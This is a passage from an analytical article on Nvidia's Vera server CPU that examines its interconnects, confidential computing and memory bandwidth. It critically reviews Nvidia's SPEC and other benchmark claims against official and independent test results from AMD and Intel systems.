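Vera's fastest external connection is NVLink-C2C, which carries 900 GB/s in each direction, or 1.8 TB/s in total, as listed in Nvidia's specifications. It is coherent, so a CPU and a GPU can work on the same data in memory without making separate copies. A GPU could read from Vera's memory at up to 73% of that memory's peak bandwidth. Where one Vera serves two Rubin GPUs, as in the NVL72, the GPUs share that rate.

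The same interface can connect two Vera chips into a server with 176 cores, up to 3 TB of memory and a combined 2.4 TB/s of memory bandwidth. Cores that read from the other chip's memory share the link's 900 GB/s of bandwidth. Nvidia says the interface connects Vera either to Rubin GPUs or to a second CPU. Its eight-GPU server, the HGX Rubin NVL8, connects the GPUs to the CPUs through PCIe instead.

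PCIe is the standard connection for network cards, storage and other devices. It consists of lanes, and a device can use several at once. Each lane of Vera's PCIe 6 moves about 8 GB/s in each direction, so a full-sized slot with 16 lanes moves about 128 GB/s each way. NVLink-C2C is therefore seven times as fast as a full-sized slot, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia unveils details of new 88-core Vera CPUs* gives the same ratio.

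Nvidia's datasheet lists 88 PCIe lanes for CPU-only systems and 96 for Vera Rubin systems. At Hot Chips, Nvidia described an I/O die with 96 lanes, so the chip evidently has 96 and servers without Rubin GPUs leave eight unused. Nvidia has not said why. Ninety-six lanes are enough for six full-sized slots, and 88 for five and a half. A server with two Vera chips has 176 lanes.

The lanes also support CXL 3.1, a protocol that lets a processor use memory on an add-in device as an extension of its own. Several servers can share a pool of this memory. CXL partly answers the objection about capacity, but a 16-lane device can deliver only about a tenth of the bandwidth of Vera's own modules, so its memory suits data that programs use less often.

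### Encryption of data in use

Servers commonly encrypt data on disks and networks, but a program normally has to keep data unencrypted in memory while working on it. Vera's Confidential Computing also encrypts data in memory, using a separate key for each virtual machine. It is based on Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture, which Grace did not support.

A GPU is outside the protected area, so it cannot read the encrypted memory. Usually, the virtual machine encrypts the data again and copies it to an unprotected area called a bounce buffer, and the GPU copies it from there and decrypts it. These extra steps take time and memory bandwidth, which would waste much of the benefit of a fast link. Vera supports TDISP, a standard that gives a device direct access to the virtual machine's memory after the device proves its identity. Nvidia says Vera is the first CPU to support this for coherent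 devices such as its GPUs.

Encryption on the NVLink-C2C connections extends the protection to a second CPU and, in the NVL72, to the whole rack. According to ServeTheHome, the GPU also checks requests from the CPU. A customer could therefore run a private model on a cloud company's machine without giving the company access to the model or its data. Nvidia claims that the protection does not compromise performance, but the white paper does not describe any benchmark that compares performance with the protection on and off.

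## Do Nvidia's benchmarks show that Vera beats x86 chips?

Nvidia's benchmarks only partly show that Vera beats x86 chips. In its SPEC results, a busy Vera core does 1.5 times the work of a core in AMD's 128-core EPYC 9755, but the two-processor Vera server is only 3% ahead of the AMD server. Official scores for the AMD chip are higher than the one Nvidia measured. With those scores, a Vera core does about 1.26 times the work of an AMD core, and the AMD server is ahead in total. Against an AMD chip with fewer, faster cores, Vera leads by about 7% per core. Nvidia gives too little detail to check its other results.

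### How SPECrate works

For a SPECrate score, the tester starts many copies of one program at once, measures how long they take, and then moves on to the next program. SPEC, the industry body that publishes the test, uses 14 programs for the integer version and lets the tester choose the number of copies. Each program gets a score:

score = copies × reference time / run time

The reference time is how long one copy takes on a reference machine. That machine is evidently a server with an older Ampere processor, which scores exactly 1.00 with one copy on SPEC's list of results. For the Python program, the reference time follows from any published result. When jia.je ran a single copy on an older AMD EPYC, it took 383 seconds and scored 1.25, so the reference time is about 479 seconds (383 × 1.25). Nvidia's Vera server ran 352 copies in 136 seconds:

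352 × 479 / 136 = 1,240

The overall score is the geometric mean of the 14 results, which is the fourteenth root of their product. Vera's results range from 483 for a compression program to 1,670 for a network simulator, and their geometric mean is 925. Doubling the result for any one program would raise the overall score by only 5%, so no single program dominates it.

### Nvidia's test

Nvidia ran the test in July 2026 on two servers with two processors each. The Vera server had 176 cores and ran 352 copies. The AMD server, made by Supermicro, had 256 cores and ran 512. Both ran two copies per core, one on each hardware thread.

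SPEC distributes its programs as source code, so each tester needs a compiler to translate them into processor instructions. Nvidia used the free compiler GCC, version 15.2, for both servers, with the same optimisation settings and memory-allocation library. The company argues that this gives a better comparison of the hardware and reflects how people compile the software that agents use.

The Vera server scored 925 and the AMD server 898. Tom's Hardware points out that Nvidia did run the programs, and that the scores are estimates only because of the reference hardware. But Nvidia published all 14 individual results only for Vera. For the AMD server, it published the total and a set of per-core comparisons, and Tom's Hardware could not work out the individual scores from these.

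### How a 3% lead becomes 1.5 and then 1.8 times

Nvidia's headline charts show performance per core:

- Vera: 925 / 176 = 5.26 points per core
- EPYC 9755: 898 / 256 = 3.51 points per core

The per-core ratio is 1.50. Nearly all of it comes from the difference in core counts, since 256 / 176 is 1.45. The calculation is legitimate, because a server that does the same work with fewer cores has faster cores, but the server's total score is only 3% higher, not 50%.

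Nvidia raises the figure from 1.5 to "up to 1.8" by selecting programs. Its main chart covers four of the 14, which Nvidia describes as Python execution, code compilation, static analysis (checking source code for errors without running it) and tool-driven workflows. These are probably the SPEC suite's Python interpreter CPython, the compilers GCC and LLVM, and the code checker Cppcheck. TechSpot confirms that CPython is one of them. According to ServeTheHome, Nvidia's lead over AMD is largest on the selected programs. Nvidia used a similar selection in August to claim a lead over AMD's newer Venice.

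Cozma and Lam object that Nvidia has simply relabelled four SPEC components as "agentic benchmarks". Nvidia is more careful in the white paper's text than in its chart. The text, as reproduced by GamesBeat, describes SPEC CPU 2026 as "a CPU-level suite rather than an agentic one" and a reasonable stand-in for some of the work. The choice of programs is sensible, since coding agents do run Python and compilers. But each SPEC copy computes without interruption for 129 to 469 seconds on Vera, while only 4% of tool calls lasted more than a minute in the developers' sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected. Short calls spend more of their time starting programs and opening files, which SPEC hardly measures.

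### Is performance per core the right measure?

When Tom's Hardware asked about the measure, Nvidia gave its usual argument that many sandboxes share a busy chip while each agent waits for one step at a time. Nvidia also makes this argument in its technical post of 21 July.

For example, 512 copies of the Python benchmark took 200 seconds in an official test of the EPYC 9755, while 352 copies took 136 seconds on Vera. Both servers complete about 2.6 copies per second, so a long queue of Python jobs would finish at about the same time on either, but each job takes about a third less time on Vera. Because both servers run two copies per core, the ratio of run times (200 / 136) is also the ratio of performance per core, 1.47. Nvidia's measure is therefore useful for comparing how long one job takes on a full server.

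The weakness of this comparison is that a full AMD server runs 45% more jobs at once. If both servers had 352 Python jobs, the AMD machine could give 160 of them a core each, and the other 192 would share cores. By ServeTheHome's rule of thumb, a thread that shares an x86 core runs at about 65% of its full speed. The 160 jobs would then take about 130 seconds, slightly less than on Vera, and the others would still take 200. This rough estimate assumes the official AMD build of the program. It also leaves out that, according to ServeTheHome, a partly loaded EPYC has more power available for each active core and can run it at a higher clock speed.

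Nvidia also calls its measure "single-thread performance under full socket load", and some coverage shortened this to "single-threaded", which is misleading because two threads were running on every core. SPEC has a separate speed test that runs one program at a time, and a tester can also run SPECrate with a single copy. Nvidia published neither result for Vera, so its SPEC data do not show how fast one program runs on an otherwise idle chip.

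### What the official scores show

Server makers submit official results to SPEC, which reviews them before publication. SPEC (2026) lists scores of 1,060 for a Dell server with two EPYC 9755s and 1,070 for another Dell model. A Supermicro server with the same memory as Nvidia's test machine evidently scored 985, although SPEC (2026) prints the number without its decimal point, as 98500. Nvidia's figure of 898 is 9% below the Supermicro score and 16% below the highest Dell score. ServeTheHome's recalculation also gives about 16%.

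ServeTheHome's larger objection is to Nvidia's choice of AMD's EPYC 9755 for the comparison. A processor has a fixed power budget, so a chip with more cores must run each at a lower clock speed when all are busy. The 9755 has 128 cores and a maximum clock speed of 4.1 GHz. AMD sells a separate F series to customers who want speed per core, and the 64-core EPYC 9575F can reach 5 GHz. ServeTheHome says the 9755's clock speed under load is 10–28% lower than those of the 9575F and the 96-core 9655. It suspects that Nvidia picked the 9755 because its total score on the benchmark compiled with GCC was close to Vera's.

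The table compares Nvidia's two estimates with official scores from SPEC's list. All the official results use compilers from the chip vendors. The last column is Vera's performance per core divided by the other chip's.

| Server | Cores | Score | Per core | Vera's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Vera (Nvidia, GCC) | 176 | 925 | 5.26 | – |
| Two EPYC 9755 (Nvidia, GCC) | 256 | 898 | 3.51 | 1.50 |
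| Two EPYC 9755 (official) | 256 | 1,070 | 4.18 | 1.26 |
| Two EPYC 9965 (official) | 384 | 1,270 | 3.31 | 1.59 |
| Two Xeon 6978P (official) | 240 | 909 | 3.79 | 1.39 |
| Two EPYC 9575F (official) | 128 | 630 | 4.92 | 1.07 |
| One EPYC 9375F (official) | 32 | 200 | 6.25 | 0.84 |

ServeTheHome puts the 9575F at roughly 4.8 to 5.0 points per core, which gives Vera a lead of 6–10%. Phoronix's tests in May, which did not use SPEC, also put Vera about 10% ahead of that chip. Cozma and Lam cite those tests as a reason to believe Olympus is fast, though they reject much of Nvidia's presentation.

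The last row goes further than ServeTheHome's recalculation. In the official results, AMD's 32-core EPYC 9375F does 19% more work per core than Vera, so Vera does not have the highest loaded per-core performance of any server chip. But the AMD chip has few cores, and its total score is less than half of one Vera's share of the two-processor result. A company can nearly always raise performance per core by selling a chip with fewer cores, so the measure is most useful for comparing chips with similar core counts.

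Vera's strength is combining fast cores with high total throughput. It does 47% more total work than the 9575F, and its cores are slightly faster. Compared with the official 9755 result, its cores are much faster, but it does 14% less total work. No AMD chip in the table beats Vera on both measures, though Vera's memory system is two years newer than theirs.

### Results for each program

Official results include every program, so they can replace the AMD scores that Nvidia withheld. This table compares Vera with the Dell server that scored 1,060. The last column again shows each score divided by the number of cores.

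| Program | Vera | EPYC 9755 | Vera's ratio per core |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCC (compiler) | 817 | 767 | 1.55 |
| gem5 (processor simulator) | 1,300 | 1,270 | 1.49 |
| ABC (circuit design) | 823 | 806 | 1.49 |
| CPython (Python interpreter) | 1,240 | 1,230 | 1.47 |
| Cppcheck (code checker) | 890 | 910 | 1.42 |
| ns-3 (network simulator) | 1,670 | 1,720 | 1.41 |
| SQLite (database) | 744 | 767 | 1.41 |
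| VPR (circuit layout) | 815 | 912 | 1.30 |
| LLVM (compiler) | 909 | 1,050 | 1.26 |
| OMNeT++ (network simulator) | 842 | 1,030 | 1.19 |
| SEAL (encryption) | 816 | 1,050 | 1.13 |
| Zstandard (compression) | 483 | 656 | 1.07 |
| NTest (board game) | 830 | 1,150 | 1.05 |
| Stockfish (chess) | 1,370 | 2,500 | 0.80 |

When whole servers are compared, Vera wins on only four programs, by at most 7%. Per core, it wins on every program except Stockfish, which evaluates chess positions with a small neural network. That work probably suits AMD's wider vector units.

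The four programs that Nvidia appears to have selected average 1.42 here, compared with 1.27 for all 14, so the selection favours Vera, but not by much. Most of the difference between this table and Nvidia's "up to 1.8" comes from the AMD scores.

### Why the compiler matters

The official AMD results use AOCC, AMD's version of the LLVM compiler, with settings that let it rearrange a program's data in memory and use an AMD memory-allocation library. Intel also has its own compiler. According to ServeTheHome, SPEC attached footnotes to a series of Intel results from the previous suite because the optimisations were so aggressive.

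Even ordinary settings can change a score considerably. On the older EPYC, jia.je got a total of 1.37 after compiling the programs with a standard optimisation level. Adding options for the specific chip, optimisation across the whole program and a different memory library raised the total by 11%, to 1.52. The effect varied between programs. The ns-3 simulator finished in 336 seconds instead of 480, but Stockfish took 589 seconds instead of 543.

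Each side has a reasonable case. Arm chip companies have focused their optimisation work on GCC, according to ServeTheHome, and agents are likely to use GCC today. Using one compiler also prevents AMD's compiler work from affecting a hardware comparison. But customers who compile performance-critical software can choose AMD's compiler, and agents could learn to do the same. Many purchasing requirements also include SPEC scores, so ServeTheHome considers the official results the most influential.

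The official comparison may be unfair to Vera, because the AMD chips used AMD's best compiler while Vera used GCC. Nobody has published a Vera score with a compiler tuned as heavily for this test. Vera's score per core is therefore best given as a range, from 1.26 times the 9755's with the compilers used so far to 1.50 times with GCC on both. If GCC lowered the 9575F's score by the same 16% as the 9755's, Vera's lead over the 9575F would grow from 7% to about 27%, and the 32-core 9375F would be level with Vera.

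Nvidia's compiler settings may also have put the AMD chip at a disadvantage. According to the white paper, the test used GCC's "-mcpu" option with the value "olympus" or, for AMD's Zen 5 core, "znver5". On Arm, this option lets the compiler use all the instructions that the core supports. On x86, it is an outdated name for "-mtune", which adapts the code to the core's timing but still restricts the compiler to a basic set of instructions. AMD's official build uses "-march=znver5", which also permits Zen 5's wide vector instructions. However, the white paper may be using "-mcpu" as shorthand for equivalent options on the two machines, in which case the settings were fair to AMD.

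ServeTheHome read Nvidia's chart as showing Vera ahead per core on every integer program. If that is true of Stockfish, the AMD server must have scored below 1,993, at least 20% less than the official 2,500. Missing vector instructions would explain such a drop, but so might weaker optimisation by GCC. Nvidia could settle this by publishing the full list of compiler commands and the AMD server's 14 results.

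The compiler may not account for the whole difference, because power settings can change the score just as much. The same Dell model scored only 896 in a second official test with the same AMD compiler (SPEC, 2026). For that test, Dell held the cores to 2.7 GHz by switching off the clock boost and limited each processor to 450 W. Nvidia did not publish the power settings of either machine, so outsiders cannot separate the effect of GCC from that of the configuration.

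That second Dell test also included SPEC's optional energy measurement. The server drew between 1,170 and 1,410 W on average, depending on the program. Nvidia advertises Vera's efficiency but did not publish the same measurement, so its SPEC results don't show how much work Vera does per watt.

### Graph traversal and ClickHouse

Nvidia reports that Vera runs PageRank 2.6 times as fast as AMD's Turin, and credits the graph prefetcher, along with memory bandwidth and the on-chip network. Bandwidth alone could explain the speedup. PageRank does little arithmetic for each byte it reads, so memory bandwidth often limits its speed, and Nvidia measured about 2.8 times as much total bandwidth on Vera as on Turin. To show how much the prefetcher contributes, Nvidia would have to run PageRank on Vera with the prefetcher on and then off.

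A second chart shows how much PageRank speeds up as it uses more cores. With 32 cores, Vera reached 29.3 times its single-core speed, which is 92% of perfect scaling. The AMD chip reached a little over 10 times its own single-core speed and stopped improving at around 20 cores. Because each chip is measured against its own single core, the chart doesn't show which chip is faster.

AMD's result depends on which cores Nvidia used and where the data was stored in memory. Dell's official test server, for example, divides each EPYC 9755 into four NUMA domains, the first of which has 32 cores and three of the chip's 12 memory channels. A program confined to that domain would run out of bandwidth early, but the same 32 threads spread across the chip could use all 12 channels. The white paper's configuration notes cover only the SPEC test, so it is unclear whether Nvidia's chart reflects a hardware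 limit or the way the threads and data were placed. The chart also stops at a quarter of the AMD chip's cores.

Nvidia claims that Vera has 1.2 times the performance of "competition" on ClickHouse, a database for analysing large tables. This is its smallest claimed gain and one of the few that involve a complete application. If the test used whole processors and the rival was again the EPYC 9755, Vera's 88 cores did 20% more work than 128 AMD cores. But the white paper's text doesn't name the rival or the queries, and ClickHouse's speed on a given chip can depend on whether a query mostly reads, sorts or groups data. The gain is much smaller than Vera's advantage in bandwidth, which suggests that the queries' performance depended on other things as well.

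### IPC and the performance counters

Nvidia claims that, with the whole chip busy, Olympus completes up to 1.9 times as many instructions per cycle as the x86 core on the four selected programs. This roughly fits its claim of up to 1.8 times the performance. If both figures come from the same program, and that program needs the same number of instructions on both chips, Vera's clock must be about 5% slower than the AMD chip's under load.

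The second condition is doubtful, because Arm and x86 programs use different instructions. Even on a single chip, a program can run slower despite a higher IPC. When jia.je added the extra compiler options on the older EPYC, Stockfish's IPC rose by 8%, from 2.27 to 2.45. But the recompiled program executed 17% more instructions, so it took about 8% longer at the same clock speed. Run time is the better measure for a buyer, and IPC is mainly useful for explaining a core's run time.

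To explain the IPC gain, Nvidia presents ratios from performance counters, circuits in the core that count events such as branches. Compared with the x86 chip, it reports these figures per clock cycle:

- up to 2.3 times as many branch predictions
- up to 3.5 times as many taken branches
- 1.9 to 2.4 times as many instruction-fetch operations
- 2.3 to 4.3 times as many back-end operations (the back end is the part of the core that executes instructions)

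Cozma and Lam criticise these figures as "undefined performance-counter ratios" that Nvidia promotes as proof of what causes the gain. Simple arithmetic supports their criticism. Suppose a program contains 100 branches, and one core runs it in 100 cycles while another needs 53. The second core handles 1.9 times as many branches per cycle, even if its branch predictor is no better and the whole gain comes from larger caches. Most of the 2.3-times figure for branch predictions could therefore result from the higher IPC rather than cause it.

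Some of the ratios are also too high to describe the same work. No selected program had an IPC ratio above 1.9, yet the ratio for taken branches reaches 3.5. For both figures to be correct, the Arm version of that program would need at least 1.8 times as many taken branches per instruction as the x86 version, which is unlikely when both are built from the same source code with the same compiler. Even the lowest back-end ratio, 2.3, exceeds the highest IPC ratio. The counters must therefore include something other than completed instructions, such as operations that the core later discards, or they count different events on the two chips. Intel, AMD and Nvidia each define their own counters, and Nvidia does not identify the ones it used.

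Nvidia also claims that its predictor makes fewer mistakes per thousand instructions than the competition's. A lower error rate would be better evidence for the neural predictor than the number of predictions per cycle, but the white paper's text gives no numbers for it.

### Reinforcement learning

The white paper's last performance claim is a 1.8-times improvement in reinforcement learning. Cozma and Lam call the evidence "an unlabeled pictogram". The text around it does not specify a model, a set of tasks, a rival processor or even what quantity improved.

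Nvidia probably means that the CPUs complete evaluations at 1.8 times the rate. The figure cannot be the speedup of a typical training run. By Amdahl's law, even an infinitely fast CPU would make a whole run 1.8 times as fast only if CPU work originally took at least 44% of the time. Making the CPU work 1.8 times as fast would speed up the whole run by that much only if the GPUs added no time.

The number also equals the highest per-core ratio in the SPEC chart. The white paper supports it by listing Vera's core features and memory results but describes no experiment, so it may be the SPEC result repeated. In March, Nvidia claimed only that Vera runs sandboxes up to 1.5 times as fast as x86 chips, and it did not explain why the later figure is higher.

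## What have tests outside Nvidia found?

Tests outside Nvidia confirm that Vera is competitive with AMD's and Intel's 2024 server chips and has far more memory bandwidth than either. They also show that it loses by wide margins on some programs that are mostly floating-point arithmetic, and that it draws about as much power as AMD's 128-core chip. Nvidia provided the hardware for the first of these tests and for the most detailed one.

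### The first Phoronix test

Phoronix published the first outside benchmarks on 26 May 2026. Nvidia invited Larabel to its headquarters in Santa Clara to run them, according to his article *NVIDIA Vera CPU Benchmarks* (2026). The test machine had one Vera processor set to 450 W, Ubuntu 24.04 with a Linux 6.18 kernel that Nvidia had patched, and the GCC 16.1 compiler. *NVIDIA "Vera" CPU Benchmarked*, a forum post by erek that quotes a news report, lists the processors Vera was compared with: AMD's EPYC 9755, 9575F and 9475F, Intel's 128-core Xeon 6980P, and Nvidia's Grace. Some of the x86 systems had two processors.

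The programs covered code compilation, memory bandwidth, video encoding, file compression, databases, and software written in Python, Java and Lua. The table shows Vera's average lead (geometric mean) over three single chips, as reported in Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Vera CPU With 88 Olympus “Arm” Cores Outperforms AMD EPYC*.

| Rival | Cores | Vera's average performance (rival = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| EPYC 9575F | 64 | 1.10 |
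| Xeon 6980P | 128 | 1.55 |
| Grace | 72 | 1.63 |

AMD later multiplied Grace's results by 1.63 to estimate how Vera would perform on other programs.

These averages compare whole chips and differ from the SPEC results. In SPEC, Vera did 47% more total work than the 9575F but only 2% more than a 120-core Xeon. The results probably differ because SPECrate keeps every core busy, while some of the Phoronix programs, such as LuaJIT, use only one core or a few. Extra cores don't help those programs, so Vera's lead is smaller than in SPEC against a chip with a few fast cores and larger against one with many slower cores.

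Vera's biggest wins were in LuaJIT, the ClickHouse database and the Renaissance set of Java programs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia offers restricted access to Vera CPU*. It compiled the Linux kernel in 20 seconds, the fastest time Phoronix recorded in that test. Nvidia describes this as twice the speed per core of a 128-core chip, which would make the whole 88-core Vera about 1.4 times as fast (2 × 88/128). In 7-Zip compression, Vera performed nearly 20% better per core than any x86 chip, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's first in-house CPU benchmarked, beats x86 and ARM chips alike*.

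In most individual tests, however, Vera did not come first. Some of the systems ahead of it may have had two processors. Vera was faster than the EPYC chips in some video encoding tests and slower in others. The 9575F did more work per core when compiling the gem5 simulator.

Vera sustained 90% of its theoretical peak memory bandwidth in STREAM, a benchmark that reads and writes large arrays. That was the highest share Phoronix had measured on any CPU.

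### How the test conditions could have affected the results

Nvidia limited the test to programs that matched its "intended markets and target use-cases", and Larabel called them a small subset of what he normally runs. The individual results are credible because these are his usual benchmarks and anyone can download and repeat them. The averages are less reliable because they depend on the choice of programs. For example, if the 1.10 in the table were the average for 20 programs, adding five on which Vera reached 60% of the AMD chip's speed would lower it to 0.97.

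The chip was a pre-release model, and Linux did not yet include all of Vera's power-management code. Finished software could raise the results. But the chips Nvidia sells could be slower if it chose an unusually good one for the test or sells Vera at lower clock speeds. Larabel also had to use Nvidia's operating-system set-up and could not install another version of Linux.

Phoronix published no measurements of power or clock speed in May, so readers could not tell whether Vera led because its design was more efficient or because it drew more power. Tom's Hardware noted that Nvidia rates Vera at 450 W, compared with 500 W for the x86 chips, but actual consumption can differ greatly from the rating.

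### Memory bandwidth and latency

The University of Bristol study of November 2026 is the most detailed independent test so far. Moore and colleagues compared one Vera processor with Grace and with two 96-core chips in servers rented from Amazon, an AMD Turin and an Intel Granite Rapids. They also ran STREAM:

| Chip | Cores | Measured bandwidth | Per core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vera | 88 | 1,088 GB/s | 12.4 GB/s |
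| Xeon 6975P-C | 96 | 553 GB/s | 5.8 GB/s |
| Grace | 72 | 449 GB/s | 6.2 GB/s |
| EPYC 9R45 (Turin) | 96 | 332 GB/s | 3.5 GB/s |

Vera reached 89% of its peak memory bandwidth, almost the same share as in the Phoronix test. It had 3.3 times Turin's total bandwidth and 3.6 times its bandwidth per core. The first figure supports Nvidia's claim of more than three times the total bandwidth, and the second is close to but below its claim of more than four times per core. But the Amazon server that ran Turin may have had fewer or slower memory modules than the chip supports. The researchers did not know the server's memory configuration, so they could not calculate its peak bandwidth.

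Twelve Vera cores reached 726 GB/s, two thirds of what all 88 achieved, no matter which cores the researchers used. On the x86 chips, they had to spread the work over the chiplets to get the best result. This is good evidence that Vera's single compute die lets programmers get high bandwidth without controlling where each thread runs.

Vera did less well on memory latency and was the slowest of the four chips when the data exceeded 512 MB, far more than any of the caches could hold. The researchers measured latency by timing a chain of reads in random order, each of which had to finish before the next could start.

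Vera had the shortest time per read with less than 128 MB of data, but the test favoured it because the program repeated the same random path. Vera has a prefetcher that records a sequence of cache misses and replays it. The researchers could not switch the prefetcher off, so they did not measure the true latency of Vera's L1 and L2 caches. Programs that repeat an irregular pattern, as many simulations do, should see a similar benefit.

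The study also confirms the pattern in Nvidia's core-to-core measurements. Passing data between two cores took about 27 nanoseconds within a Turin cluster, 130 to 244 between Turin clusters, and at most 77 on Vera.

### Scientific programs and floating-point arithmetic

The Bristol results help fill a gap in Nvidia's July documents, which had no dedicated floating-point scores. Vera was the fastest chip on eight of the nine NAS Parallel Benchmarks, a standard set of small scientific programs. On the ninth, CG, Turin was 22% faster with a large input, but Vera was faster with a smaller one. With the large input, Vera had almost 95 times as many TLB misses per operation as Turin, so it often had to look up where its data was in memory.

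Across six full applications, Vera averaged 1.89 times the speed of Grace, and the Xeon averaged 1.72 times. Vera did best where memory bandwidth matters. It ran OpenFOAM, which simulates the flow of air and liquids, 2.2 times as fast as Grace, and the weather model WRF 2.1 times as fast. The Xeon's average depended heavily on two programs with a lot of vector arithmetic. The Xeon was 1.65 times as fast as Vera in the molecular simulator GROMACS and 1.64 times as fast in the materials program CASTEP.

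Vera's largest defeat was in miniBUDE, a small program that predicts how two molecules fit together. Turin was 2.38 times as fast. Nearly all the data fits in the L1 cache, so Vera's memory bandwidth doesn't help, and the performance counters explain the result:

1. Each Vera core executed 3.91 times as many instructions as each Turin core, mainly because one vector instruction handles 128 bits on Vera and 512 on Turin.
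2. Vera completed 1.81 times as many instructions per cycle.
3. It therefore needed 2.16 times as many cycles (3.91 / 1.81).
4. The rest of the difference (2.38 / 2.16) implies that Turin's clock was about 10% faster.

Vera had a much higher IPC but took more than twice as long, so Nvidia's IPC figures are a poor guide to its speed on software that uses long vectors. Vera's slowness on such software matters less to buyers who also have GPUs, because many of these programs, including GROMACS and CASTEP, can run on GPUs.

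Phoronix tested Vera again in October, this time running scientific programs on a server with two processors. It compared them with pairs of EPYC 9575F, EPYC 9755 and Xeon 6980P chips. ServerNews' *NVIDIA Vera показал превосходство над чипами AMD и Intel в HPC-бенчмарках* (2026) reports that Vera had the best average and did especially well on programs limited by memory bandwidth. Both AMD systems had memory in all 24 of their channels, so missing memory modules cannot explain Vera's lead in this test. AMD won some of the tests, according to TweakPC's *NVIDIA*.

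### Measured clock speed and power

The October test also supplied the measurements missing in May. ServerNews gives these peak clock speeds:

| Chip | Peak clock speed |
|---|---|
| Vera | 3.2–3.3 GHz |
| Xeon 6980P | 3.9 GHz |
| EPYC 9755 | 4.3 GHz |
| EPYC 9575F | 5.0 GHz |

Vera's lead on many programs therefore comes from doing more work per cycle, as Nvidia says, not from a fast clock. These peak clock speeds cannot be used to work out how much more it does per cycle, because AMD's chips slow down when all their cores are busy. According to the miniBUDE counters, the clock speeds of Vera and a fully loaded Turin differ by only about 10%.

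Two Vera processors drew 842 W on average and 1,044 W at most. Two EPYC 9755s drew about the same, two EPYC 9575Fs drew slightly more, and the two Xeons drew nearly 1,000 W. Vera's peak was 522 W per processor, above its 450 W rating. The rating is for sustained heat, so a short peak can exceed it, and the reading may also include the memory's power draw.

TweakPC reports that Vera led in performance per watt in several measurements. Vera and the EPYC 9755 drew similar power, so Vera's efficiency lead over that chip on any program is roughly the same as its speed lead. If the AMD readings leave out memory, adding Nvidia's figures for memory power (100 W per processor for DDR5 and 40 W for Vera's memory) would widen that efficiency lead. The two-processor Vera system would then draw about 11% less than the EPYC 9755 system if Vera's reading also leaves out memory, or 19% less if it already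 includes it.

Nvidia claims a much larger gain for OpenFOAM. In November, it advertised 2.4 times the performance per watt of existing systems in its own tests, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA's Vera CPU Takes Aim at x86 in Scientific Computing* (2026). Even with the adjustment for memory, Vera would have to run OpenFOAM about twice as fast as the EPYC 9755 to reach that figure. In the Phoronix test, Vera was ahead of the EPYC systems only some of the time, depending on the data set. Nvidia's claim may be true of a different rival or a particular simulation, but buyers can't count on the same gain over every Turin server.

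### Tests on general server software

Tom's Hardware tested its own Vera server against Turin and Granite Rapids in October. The tests included SPEC, Python, databases, compilation and video encoding. *Benchmarking Nvidia’s Vera CPU for the data center* reports that Vera had the best Python results and unmatched memory bandwidth, and concludes that Nvidia's claims "aren't full of hot air". The Python result matters most for Nvidia's argument because much agent software is written in Python.

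Outsiders no longer depend on Nvidia for access to Vera. Roach reported on 28 October 2026 that Oracle's cloud customers could rent Vera without GPUs (*Nvidia and Oracle bring Vera CPU instances online in multi-gigawatt deployment*).

All these comparisons use x86 chips from 2024. Tom's Hardware tested AMD's 2026 generation in *AMD Zen 6 EPYC ‘Venice’ deep dive and benchmarking* and concluded in the headline that one model, the EPYC 9686F, "outclasses" Vera.

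### Tests by customers and partners

Several companies tested Vera on their own software, and Nvidia has publicised the results. The search company Perplexity ran the test closest to an agent's daily work, copying a code repository into sandboxes and running the project's tests there. Nvidia reports that Vera finished about 1.5 times as fast as an x86 chip and started simultaneous sandboxes up to 1.9 times as fast. Unlike SPEC, this test includes starting programs and handling many small files.

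The speedup of 1.5 is surprisingly large compared with the Brown University experiments, in which more than doubling the clock speed made a single agent's median task only 1.15 times as fast. Perplexity's test suite may have spent more of its time computing, or the x86 chip may have slowed down more when many sandboxes ran at once. Nvidia names neither the x86 chip nor the repository, so nobody else can check either explanation. The speedup also applies only to the work done by tools, so an agent as a whole would gain less.

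Redpanda, whose software passes streams of messages between programs, compared Vera with Turin and Granite Rapids. Nvidia's advertised claim of up to six times lower latency comes from this test. ServeTheHome reports that Vera's slowest responses were much faster than the other chips' and that it was also well ahead in database queries, but calls the results "third-party (ish)" because Nvidia had given Redpanda early access.

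A processor that is only 1.5 times as fast can cut latency sixfold on a busy server, because requests form a queue that grows very quickly as the server nears its limit. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, the average response time is 1 / (capacity − load). If 90 requests arrive per second, a server that can handle 100 per second takes 1/10 of a second on average, and one that can handle 150 takes 1/60. At 30 requests per second, the faster server's latency would be only 1.7 times lower, so the advantage depends heavily on the load that the tester chooses.

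Nvidia also reports that its partner Starburst, which sells software for analysing large data sets, measured a threefold speedup on large database queries. Nvidia says another partner, the AI company Prime Intellect, found that Vera's memory latency stayed low as more jobs ran in parallel. The latency result agrees with Nvidia's own test, though the Bristol researchers did not measure latency under rising load.

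None of these companies is a neutral tester. Perplexity was considering Vera for its next production system, and software companies such as Redpanda and Starburst benefit when Nvidia advertises their products. Nvidia also chose which results to promote. The partner tests are useful evidence that real applications can run faster on Vera, but they probably show better results than a typical customer would get.

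### What software tuning can add

In November, at the supercomputing conference SC26, Nvidia claimed that software optimisation can make Vera up to 39% faster. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia claims Vera CPU can gain up to 39% performance boost*, adds that Vera speeds up older code without changes. Most programs will gain less than 39% from optimisation, since that figure is a maximum.

The Bristol study shows where such gains could come from. CASTEP spends most of its time multiplying matrices, and the researchers used a free mathematics library that nobody had yet tuned for Olympus. Nvidia offers its own optimised library. GROMACS ran faster on Vera with Arm's older NEON vector instructions than with the newer SVE, so choosing the newest option can reduce performance.

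The outside tests may therefore understate what Vera can do, but it would be wrong to add 39% to its lead, because the Bristol researchers did not use Intel's or AMD's optimised libraries either. On the Xeon, the compiler also built miniBUDE with vectors half as long as the chip supports. Even the maximum claimed gain of 39% would not reverse Vera's clearest losses. Vera would still be about 15% slower than the untuned Xeon in both GROMACS and CASTEP, and Turin would still be 1.7 times as fast as Vera in miniBUDE.

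## How does Vera compare with other server CPUs of 2026, and who is buying it?

Vera leads AMD's 2024 chips, but that lead shrinks or disappears against AMD's 2026 chips. By AMD's figures, its 96-core Venice processor does about 20% more work per core than Vera, and the 256-core model does more than twice as much in total. Vera is on sale and in use, but Nvidia does not report how much it earns from CPUs, and most of its CPUs go into machines that also contain its GPUs.

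### The 2026 rivals

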